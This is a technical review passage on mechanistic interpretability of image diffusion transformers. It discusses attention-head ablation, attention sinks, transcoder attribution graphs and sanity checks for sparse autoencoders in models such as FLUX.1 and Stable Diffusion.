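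In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the 1,368 attention heads of FLUX.1-dev (57 blocks of 24) by their sensitivity to the word "nude". A head's sensitivity is the average attention that the word receives from the 5 percent of image positions that attend to it most. Suppressing the most sensitive 5 percent of heads, about 68, removed the nudity from the example picture, while suppressing the least sensitive 99 percent did not.

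Zhang, Chen and colleagues suppressed a head in this experiment by setting its attention from every image position to the word "nude" to zero. The head still attended to the other words and to the rest of the image. The 1 percent of heads left unsuppressed, about 14, were the only ones through which the image could attend directly to "nude". All 1,368 heads still processed everything else, so those 14 did not produce the picture by themselves.

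This is good evidence that the word can take effect through few heads, but it comes only from example pictures of one concept. The result is also less surprising given that, across 1,500 prompts for ordinary objects, the top 5 percent of heads accounted for 78.2 percent of the total sensitivity. If "nude" follows the same pattern, suppressing those heads removes most of the image's direct attention to the word, which is close to deleting the word from the prompt. The experiment shows how the concept enters the image, but not which heads then generate the body.

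### Heads that attend to the prompt may matter little later

In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many of the heads that attend most to the prompt could be switched off with little effect on whether the picture matched the prompt. They studied Qwen-Image-2512, which has 1,440 heads. Its text encoder is a language model that wraps the prompt in a chat template, so a few template tokens, such as a marker that closes the user's turn, follow the prompt. For short prompts, these tokens received 78 percent of the image's attention to text.

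Li, Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention each one directs from the image to the prompt's own words. They then removed the top-ranked heads entirely for the last 80 percent of denoising steps. GenEval measures whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. HPSv3 predicts which pictures people prefer.

| Heads removed | Chosen by | GenEval | LPIPS from original | HPSv3 |
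|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 | – | 9.56 |
| 216 | Attention to prompt words | 75.8 | 0.21 | 9.47 |
| 288 | Attention to prompt words | 75.5 | 0.29 | 9.29 |
| 360 | Attention to prompt words | 74.7 | 0.39 | 8.76 |
| 288 | Attention to template tokens | 69.6 | – | 8.03 |
| 288 | Random choice | 51.3 | – | 4.86 |

Removing 360 heads, a quarter of the total, for 80 percent of the steps cuts joint-attention computation by 20 percent and lowers the GenEval score by 1.4 points. Li, Li and colleagues call these heads causally inert. That is roughly true of their effect on GenEval, but removing them changes the image, with an LPIPS of 0.39. This is larger than any of the distances in the earlier table for SDXL Turbo, where Surkov and colleagues replaced a whole block's update with a few features per position.

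The heads may also matter more in the first fifth of the steps, when Li, Li and colleagues left them on because the model determines the object's identity then. After that, the noisy picture probably contains enough of the object for the network to continue without the prompt.

In another experiment, they generated an apple and a banana in a single denoising step each and copied the heads' internal values from the banana run into the apple run, a few heads at a time. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt, and never became a banana. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, copying about 18 percent of the heads turned the apple into a banana. Of the 270 heads that attend least to the prompt, 89 were in the first ten of the model's 60 blocks,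 and copying only those 89 was enough for a clean switch.

The copied values include those at the image positions, so copying them transfers part of an unfinished banana along with any instruction to draw one. Copying only the values for the text tokens never produced a banana, even when Li, Li and colleagues did it in every block. Copying the values from 89 heads can therefore be enough to replace the apple with a banana, but this doesn't show that the model stores the concept of a banana in those heads.

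The template tokens seem to help preserve the object. Blocking their attention to the prompt words left the apple largely intact, while blocking their attention to the image destroyed it within the first two blocks. Li, Li and colleagues infer that the object's identity passes from the prompt into the image in the first block and from the image into the template tokens in the second. They call the template tokens *registers* because later blocks can then retrieve the object's identity from them.

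A different group of heads attends almost entirely from one part of the image to another. Switching off even a small fraction of these turned the example images into mosaics of unrelated patches. Random removal probably did so much damage because a random fifth of all heads includes about a fifth of these rendering heads, which choosing heads by their attention to the prompt would mostly leave on.

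### Removing the positions that attract most attention

The template tokens in Qwen-Image are *attention sinks*, positions that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its sinks. At every step, they found the position that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer and stopped the head from attending to it. That position had received about 9.5 percent of the attention on average.

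Removing the sinks visibly changed the pictures, but they matched their prompts as well as before. Over 553 prompts, the CLIP similarity changed by −0.0005, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007, while the average LPIPS distance from the original picture was 0.189. Measuring only the match with the prompt would therefore miss the effect of removing the sinks.

To check whether this was specific to sinks, Wu and Summa masked the same position in every head of the layer. Masking the strongest sink changed the picture by 0.347, and masking a random position changed it by 0.053. The gap may partly reflect a difference between text and image. Over 99.9 percent of the sinks were text tokens, but if the random positions came from the whole sequence, most were image patches, which far outnumber text tokens. Masking a random text token would be a fairer comparison.

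The match with the prompt held even with 50 positions masked, but a human preference score fell. It fell by 0.005 more than under random masking when ten positions were masked, and by 0.020 more when 50 were masked.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. The study tested two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and Infinity-2B, which generates a picture from coarse to fine scales. The table gives the average change over four scores for prompt matching and preference.

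| Intervention on 50 heads | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage attention to the sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Set the sinks' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Remove the heads entirely | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In the two diffusion models, most of the loss came from removing the heads' other functions. Removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks from Z-Image lowered the scores by 2.36 percent, only somewhat more than removing 50 random heads (1.84 percent) or the 50 with the weakest sinks (1.60 percent).

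Infinity-2B's output depends heavily on one component, the first token, which represents the whole canvas at the coarsest scale. Removing this token throughout generation cut the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, but removing it only from the fourth scale onwards cut the score to 62.90. By the fourth scale, the later tokens apparently contain most of the information needed to generate the image.

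### A short list of heads for the whole picture

The experiments on copper, nudity and spatial relations test whether a few heads determine a named property. GenEval and CLIP similarity also test for named properties, because they measure how well a picture fits its prompt. Many different pictures fit the prompt "an apple", so an intervention can replace one with another without lowering the score.

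To show that a few heads determine the whole picture, researchers would need to find a small set of heads that reproduces it without the others. None of these studies looked for one. The pruning of Qwen-Image is the closest to such a test, and its result suggests that a few heads are not enough. It kept all 1,440 heads for the first fifth of the steps and 1,080 at each later step, yet the pictures still differed from the originals by an average LPIPS of 0.39. Replacing the removed heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero might have kept the pictures closer to the originals.

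## Tracing how features combine, and how much a pruned graph explains

Switching off a component can show that a picture depends on it, but not what the component depends on. To explain why a feature for red is active in a picture of a stop sign, a researcher has to trace it back to earlier features, and from those to the words of the prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues do this for FLUX.1 Schnell by building an *attribution graph*, in which each point (vertex) is usually a feature and each link (edge) measures how much one feature contributes to a later one.

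### Features that bridge a layer

SAE features are hard to connect in this way. An SAE splits the activation at one point in the network, and between two such points there is usually a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), with thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically involves many neurons, so its effect on a feature beyond the MLP changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it doesn't show whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English ones would too.

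Dunefsky and colleagues instead replace the MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input $x$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty during training keeps most of $z$ at zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, the input pattern it responds to, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is therefore

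$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The product in brackets is the same for every input. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, the contribution is 2.

The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 keep the image and the text in separate streams, which have their own MLPs and interact only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, with 82 to 605 active at each image position and 23 to 394 at each text position, depending on the block. The transcoders also receive the denoising step as input. Without it, the image transcoders performed about as well, but the text transcoders had about twice the error in one block and needed at least 3.5 times as many active features in another.

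Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs of the same design at three blocks. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoders had the harder task of predicting it from the MLP's input. Even so, the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly lower for the same number of active features. In a test network with known features, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that transcoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE.

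Small errors at each layer can still add up to a large change in the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely each MLP is matched, from replacement, which is how the whole model behaves with transcoders in it. In language models, transcoders changed the predictions substantially more than sparse versions of the MLPs' own neurons did. With all 32 transcoders in FLUX.1 Schnell, the final image codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The composition and main objects mostly stayed the same, while textures and small objects changed.

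### A linear model for one input

To avoid these accumulated errors, Mazur and colleagues trace a *local replacement model*, which matches the original model, apart from rounding, on one prompt, one noise sample and one denoising step. They adapted this method from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it for language models.

The method replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus a stored correction for the transcoder's error. Attention weights stay fixed at what they were on this input, so each head adds up values from other positions in fixed proportions. Normalization layers, which divide an activation by its spread, also keep the divisor they used on this input. As long as the same features stay active, every path from an earlier feature to a later one consists only of additions and multiplications by constants.

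The target of a graph is one feature at one position. Mazur and colleagues explain its *preactivation* $h$, the value before ReLU. An earlier feature contributes

$$A_i = z_i\,(g \odot m)\cdot d_i,$$

where $m$ is a list of factors by which FLUX.1 scales the MLP's output. The gradient $g$ is the rate at which $h$ changes with each value in the running total just after the source's block. It includes paths through attention, so a feature at a text position can contribute to a feature at an image position. It also makes the weight specific to the prompt, unlike the fixed product $d_i \cdot e_j$.

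Two other kinds of vertex cover what the features leave out. An error vertex contains the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed, and an input vertex contains the encoded prompt or the noisy image as it enters the first block. If $b$ collects the constant terms, then

$$h - b = \sum A_{\text{features}} + \sum A_{\text{errors}} + \sum A_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the network attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended.

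The same gap matters for image layout. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, the attention head for spatial relations compares words such as "above" with positions in the image. For "above", the attention scores form a smooth vertical gradient, which later heads use to place the object. A graph with fixed attention would take that gradient as given and omit the comparison that produced it.

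### From 10,000 vertices to about 300

Mazur and colleagues build a graph backwards from a target. They first find every source that contributes at least 0.001 to the target, then repeat the calculation for the most influential of those sources, 50 at a time. They stop after 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics card. Features they found but did not trace further go into a second kind of error vertex, called a truncation error.

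The next step merges each feature's vertices across positions and adds up their contributions. If a feature adds 3 to the target from one position and subtracts 3 from another, the merged edge is zero. Mazur and colleagues keep a map of where each feature was active, but this does not undo the cancellation.

Pruning then removes vertices with little influence. To calculate influence, Mazur and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each vertex and scale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a vertex's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the target. For example, if one feature supplies half the input of a second, and the second supplies 40 percent of the target's input, the first has an influence of 0.2 through that path. In each stream, they keep the top vertices that make up 80 percent of the influence, and then the top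 edges that make up 98 percent of what remains. They keep all the error vertices.

The table gives the median sizes for 86 graphs from their case studies.

| Stage | Vertices, image targets | Vertices, text targets | Edges, image targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate positions | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| Merged positions | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
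| Pruned | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Across both kinds of target, pruning cuts the number of vertices by an average factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by about 10. The larger drop from 10,356 to 900 vertices comes mainly from merging error and input vertices, which appear separately at almost every position. At most about 1,000 of the original vertices can be features, because each feature needs its own backward pass. The drop therefore doesn't measure how often the same feature recurs across a picture, and it would be a mistake to apply the same reduction to the active entries of an SAE, as in the guess of 800 distinct features for PEAK.

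A typical pruned graph for a target in layer 12 has 310 vertices. Up to 50 of them are errors and inputs, which leaves about 260 features. That is still a lot to read, with more than 50 edges per vertex. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 vertices of each graph and grouped related features by hand.

The size of a pruned graph also depends on the number of backward passes. On a fixed set of 30 targets, raising that number from 500 to 1,500 increased the average size from 317 to 652 vertices. The larger graphs predicted the effects of ablation only slightly better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.658 to 0.691.

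### How much of the target the graph accounts for

The contributions must sum to $h - b$, so Mazur and colleagues can calculate what share of the target each kind of source accounts for. The table shows the averages.

| Source | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Errors | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Contributions below the thresholds | 7.5% | 0.7% |
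| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

For text targets, the features account for most of the preactivation. For image targets, they account for less than half, and 30 percent comes from error vertices, which can't be traced to earlier sources or interpreted. Part of this 30 percent is truncation error, which a larger budget would reduce. The rest is what the transcoders' dictionary doesn't capture, and reducing it would require better transcoders.

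The 46 percent is also a net figure. It could come from features that add 90 percent and others that subtract 44 percent, in which case looking only at the positive ones would give a misleading picture of the target.

The shares cover only the edges that end at the target. The features at the start of those edges receive some of their own input from error vertices. If features supply 80 percent of the input at each of three steps, only about 51 percent of the influence passes through features at every step.

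Ameisen and colleagues measured this difference in an 18-layer language model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, as in DifFRACT, their graph for one example prompt scored 0.78 for completeness, which gives credit for each node whose inputs are mostly explained. The same graph scored 0.37 when they counted only influence that could be traced all the way from the prompt to the output.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, raised the second score to 0.61 for that prompt. For another prompt, they shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter paths may not reflect the model's actual computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still match its behaviour.

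Smaller graphs are also less complete. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reached a completeness of 0.87 with 236 vertices, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27, a graph small enough to read in a few minutes.

### One feature is not a picture

Even a complete graph would explain only one feature at one position and one denoising step. The layer-12 image transcoder has about 192 active features at each of 1,024 positions, or nearly 197,000 active entries per step. Computing a graph for every entry would take about 15 years on one graphics card, at 40 minutes per graph. Many of the graphs would be nearly identical, but together they would still cover only one layer and one step.

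The graphs also cover only the 16 blocks that Mazur and colleagues analysed, and the activations pass through another 41 blocks before the model produces the image. The 46 percent is therefore a share of one feature's preactivation, not a share of the image.

The restriction to a single step affects how to read one of the study's main results, the decline in the text stream's share of contributions during denoising. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps and added up the absolute contributions from each stream. The text stream's share fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent at the last. Most of the fall came by the second step, when the image stream already supplied 71.4 percent.

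The noisy image that enters the last step already contains what the text contributed at earlier steps, and the graph counts all of that as image input. The 5 percent text share therefore understates the prompt's influence on the finished details. The low image share at the start is to be expected, because the image is then pure noise.

Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures (72.2 percent), while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. This result supports the timing described above and agrees with the SAE evidence that layout forms early.

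The shift was almost the same in FLUX.1-dev, where the image share rose from 22.1 to 93.9 percent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it rose from 8.5 to only 63.9 percent, so the text keeps a direct role for longer in that model.

### Predicted and actual effects

The local replacement model matches the original on its one input by design, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different methods. A better test is to change something and see whether both respond the same way.

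Mazur and colleagues took the 30 most influential features in each of the 86 graphs and removed them one at a time from the original FLUX.1 Schnell, subtracting exactly what each feature contributed at its own position. They then measured how much the preactivations of the other 29 features changed and compared these changes with the influence that the graph predicted.

The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Ameisen and colleagues found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs therefore contain information about the original network. This evidence comes from ordinary ablation, without the extreme strengths common in steering.

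The test checks only the order of the effects. The predicted influence has no sign or unit, so it can't be used to tell whether removing a feature will raise or lower another, or by how much. Pairs with similar predictions sometimes had actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. Some of the correlation might also come from position alone, if features near one another tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Comparing the graph with a prediction based only on layer and position would test this.

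Predictions also get worse across more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a concern for any attempt to extend a graph through the 41 remaining blocks of FLUX.1.

### Features that a ranking by activation misses

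Ranking features by their activation on the relevant words is a simple way to choose them for an edit. However, this ignores weights, even though an edge is the product of an activation and a weight, and it misses features that act from other positions.

For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", ranking features by activation finds those that respond to the words "baseball bat". The graph also contains *context features*, which typically respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove" and are not active on "baseball bat". They must be active elsewhere in the prompt, and attention carries their contribution to the target.

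Mazur and colleagues suppressed either five context features or five concept features on 16 prompts with three seeds each. Suppressing the context features left a plain stick, with the right shape but no longer recognisable to annotators as a bat, in 87.5 percent of pictures, compared with 27.1 percent for the concept features. Suppressing the concept features more often replaced or removed the object altogether (45.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for the context features). A vision-language model labelled many of the sticks as clear bats, which lowered the 87.5 percent figure to 37.5 percent.

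The ranking fails to identify a *suppressor feature* for a different reason. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so a feature that suppresses a cat and a feature that helps draw a dog can look alike on a dog prompt. Only the sign of the edge distinguishes them. On a cat prompt, the suppressor is inactive and does not appear in the ranking.

The graph can reveal features that suppress a target feature because it explains the target's preactivation, which can fall below zero when other features push it down. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. They tested this suppressor by trying to turn dogs into cats in 36 pictures. Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog but produced a cat only once. Doing both produced a cat in 13 pictures, or 36.1 percent.

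The joint edit used weaker strengths than either single edit, and Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less clean. Suppressing the dog features at that weaker strength, together with an unrelated feature, would show more clearly whether the suppressor itself was responsible for the effect.

### Four features and a white stop sign

FLUX.1 Schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red, features for the requested colour have negative edges, but text features that associate stop signs with red have positive edges, which often outweigh the negative ones.

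Mazur and colleagues tested whether the graph helps choose which features to suppress. Every edit multiplied the activation of the red feature by −80, and most did the same to three companion features. Only the method of choosing the companions varied. One annotator labelled the results blind for eight prompts, with 30 seeds each.

| Companions chosen by | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
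|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Activation together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's 82.1 percent is not significantly better than the 76.7 percent for co-activation, a method that needs no graph and would work with an SAE. The graph's clearer advantage is that the features chosen with it destroyed fewer objects, 13.8 percent against 21.7 percent. But when a vision-language model labelled the pictures, the gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was not significant.

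Nearly all the damage from the graph-chosen features came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where the strawberry disappeared with all 30 random seeds. About three objects were destroyed in the other 210 pictures. Red may be so important to recognising a strawberry that suppressing its associations removes the fruit. However, three of the eight prompts came from an earlier experiment in which the same graph-chosen features had already worked well, so the comparison probably favours them somewhat.

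The results on other models are more favourable to the graph. Among FLUX.1-dev pictures that were red before the edit, features chosen with the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9 percent of cases and destroyed the object in 7.2 percent, compared with 62.7 and 31.3 percent for features chosen by co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph-chosen features again did better but destroyed a third of the objects. A vision-language model supplied all the labels for both models.

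A multiplier of −80 is a very large change, so a separate experiment tested whether strong edits damage pictures regardless of which feature is edited. Suppressing the main source of a feature for reflections, at a strength of −30, removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. Suppressing two features from the same layer, with about 1 percent of the main source's direct contribution, left all 85 pictures unchanged at the same strength. At least in this case, the differences in contribution shown in the graph matched the differences in effect on the pictures.

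Tracing a feature did not always make it possible to control the picture. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness, and their graph contained further emptiness features. When they amplified these emptiness features, 12.5 percent of pictures had no cat, compared with 8.75 percent without amplification. Suppressing the text features for the cat itself removed it from all 80 pictures.

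## Whether sparsity shows that the components are the network's own

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce short lists of active features because their training limits how many can be active. A short list is therefore weak evidence about the generator, unless we have some reason to think that the generator computes with the same features.

Sparsity might be evidence that the components are the network's own, much as simplicity can be a reason to favor a scientific theory. Suppose each activation is the sum of a few out of thousands of possible causes, such as a wheel, fur or a red surface. A dictionary with the wrong directions would usually need more terms, because each direction would mix several causes. The dictionary that needs the fewest terms would then be the one whose directions match the causes.

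### When the simplest description is the true one

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this argument in *Beyond the Black Box*. They start from *causal minimality*, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In their account of how pictures arise, parts combine into wholes. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. The theory links each part to every whole it belongs to.

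The theorem requires four conditions. The concepts at each level, together with some independent noise, must determine the picture, and the picture must determine them. Probabilities must vary smoothly. Each whole must take enough values, with different enough effects on its parts, that the parts can be told apart.

The last condition, on sparsity, requires each part to belong to some set of wholes that have no other part in common. If bicycles and cars share only wheels, comparing them isolates the wheels. But if knights always appear on horses, no comparison can separate the knight from the horse, and a model learns them as one concept.

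Now take a second model that produces exactly the same distribution of pictures, meets the first two conditions and gives no whole more parts than it really has. Each concept $\hat Z_i$ in this model then matches a single true concept:

$$\hat Z_i = h_i(Z_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\pi$ reorders the list and $h_i$ is an invertible function. The model may measure "wheel" on a different scale, but it can't mix wheels with doors. The proof starts from the prompts. Each word influences a block of visual concepts, overlaps between blocks isolate single concepts, and those concepts then take the place of the words at the next level of detail.

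This is a strong result, but the concepts it identifies are what Kong and colleagues define as factors of the real process behind the data, such as age or pose. They contrast these with a network's learned features, which are often entangled. A dictionary could match the factors behind photographs perfectly even if the generator used different features to produce its images.

### Four, ten and a hundred active features

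To apply the theorem to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kong and colleagues trained SAEs with 5,120 features at three denoising steps and linked features across steps with a standard causal-discovery algorithm. In one example, a feature from the noisiest step covered a cat's whole face, while features from the least noisy step covered its eyes and mouth.

An experiment on the role of sparsity varied the number of active features at the middle step and generated 100 pictures of pandas. It measured the features' overlap (the intersection over union of their heatmaps) and coverage (the share of the picture that the heatmaps cover together).

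| Active features | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26.4% ± 17.2 |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 47.9% ± 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37.5% ± 17.3 |

Ten active features did better than 100 on both measures and covered much more of the panda than four did. The difference in overlap between four and ten is small, only about 1.3 standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations across the 100 pictures. Kong and colleagues say coverage is low with four features because so few can't account for the whole image, but this doesn't explain why coverage also falls between ten and 100.

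Coverage measures where features are active, not how much of the picture they produce. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate limit gives tidier heatmaps for pandas, but it does not show that the features are the network's own.

Another difference is that the theorem limits how many parts each whole has, while the SAE limits how many features are active at once. Kong and colleagues describe the SAE as an approximation to the theorem's condition. Since nobody knows how many parts the true concepts have, a researcher can't use the theorem to choose between four, ten or 100 active features.

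A separate test with 10,000 prompts switched off the most active feature at one step and regenerated the picture. The LPIPS distance from the original was 0.220 at the noisiest step, 0.020 at the middle step and 0.002 at the least noisy step. This fits the other evidence that layout forms early. But any disturbance at an early step has more steps in which to grow, so the test needs a comparison with a random change of the same size.

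### Checking the assumptions

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may be unable to validate assumptions about the unobserved process directly. For example, no measurement inside Stable Diffusion can establish whether knights and horses ever appear separately in the world's pictures. Researchers can check whether the graph they learned is sparse in the required way, but this doesn't show that the true graph is.

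Researchers can also compare the generator's pictures with real ones, since the theorem requires the two distributions to match exactly. In practice, generators have an FID above zero, so they probably don't meet this requirement. How much a small mismatch matters is an open question, although Kong and colleagues cite encouraging results on approximate identification.

Researchers can test one consequence of the theorem by training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights, called seeds, and comparing the features. If both dictionaries match the true concepts, they must also match each other, apart from order and scale.

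In language models, sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn only some of the same features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature in one dictionary as shared if it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other. In five models, 47 to 63 percent of features were shared. That is far above chance, but the other 37 to 53 percent depended on the seed.

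The unshared features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have weak individual effects, but the low-dimensional spaces they span recur across runs. In two dimensions, every run would find the same plane but choose different axes in it. That would make the plane, but not the number of axes in the dictionary, a property of the network.

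### High scores without the true features

The surest way to test whether an SAE finds the right features is to give it data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers produced by adding about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features.

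When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only three of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

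In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK now recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. They recovered mostly the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction error.

These percentages don't transfer to image generators. The artificial features occur independently, while image features such as wheels and roads occur together. The artificial features are also much more crowded, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions, compared with 5,120 in 1,280 dimensions for Surkov and colleagues. But the failure shows that you can't tell from explained variance whether a dictionary has recovered the network's own features. With ten active features, Surkov and colleagues' larger dictionaries explained 67 to 74 percent of the variance in the two blocks compared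 earlier, about the same as the SAEs that failed here.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

We have no list of a real network's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training was restricted. They froze the feature directions at random values, froze the encoder that determines which features are active, or kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features.

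| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. The editing test tries to change one fact without changing others, for example to move Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. Its score is the average of success at each of these two aims. In a further test, a language model described the near-random features almost as well as the trained ones, scoring 0.88 on the near-random features and 0.90 on the trained ones.

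Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. This is a fair conclusion for the near-random directions, but it overrates the fully random ones. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it completely fails half of the test and completely passes the other half. The fully random directions scored 0.554, only slightly better than no edit. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 probing comparisons and 20 of the 30 editing comparisons.

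The near-random dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it has learned. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a learned feature to about 0.31, but the editing score was still 0.681. So directions that are at most loosely aligned with the network's own can pass the usual tests.

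Their only check on vision used CLIP, which represents pictures but doesn't generate them. They visually compared the pictures that activated trained features with those that activated random features, without scoring them. Some trained features in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

No one seems to have run a similar test on an image generator. Kong and colleagues compare their edits with many other ways of removing a concept, but not with a random dictionary. Xu and colleagues' main editing benchmark also doesn't include a random direction for comparison. Repeating either experiment with frozen directions would take fairly little compute.

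### A few very large activations

Transformers often have *massive activations*, a few values that are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers of the language models that Delisle and Tan studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in a single direction. An SAE can then score well by reconstructing little more than that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

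The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Suppose it is the horizontal axis and the activation is $(8, 0)$. One feature along the axis, at strength 8, reconstructs the activation. Two features with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each at strength 5, also reconstruct it, because their vertical parts cancel. Removing the first of these two leaves $(4, -3)$, which changes the vertical value from 0 to $-3$.

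TopK does not favour the single feature, so each run splits the direction differently. Removing one piece then does a lot of damage, mostly because the remaining pieces no longer cancel out. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Ranking features by ablation can therefore put artefacts of the dictionary at the top, although across the whole dictionary important features were slightly more likely to recur in another run.

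Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the models where important features had been less reproducible than the rest, this raised the share of the top 50 features found in another run from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

The problem also occurs in networks that represent images. In DINOv2, an SAE explained 98.7 percent of the variance but missed 34 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

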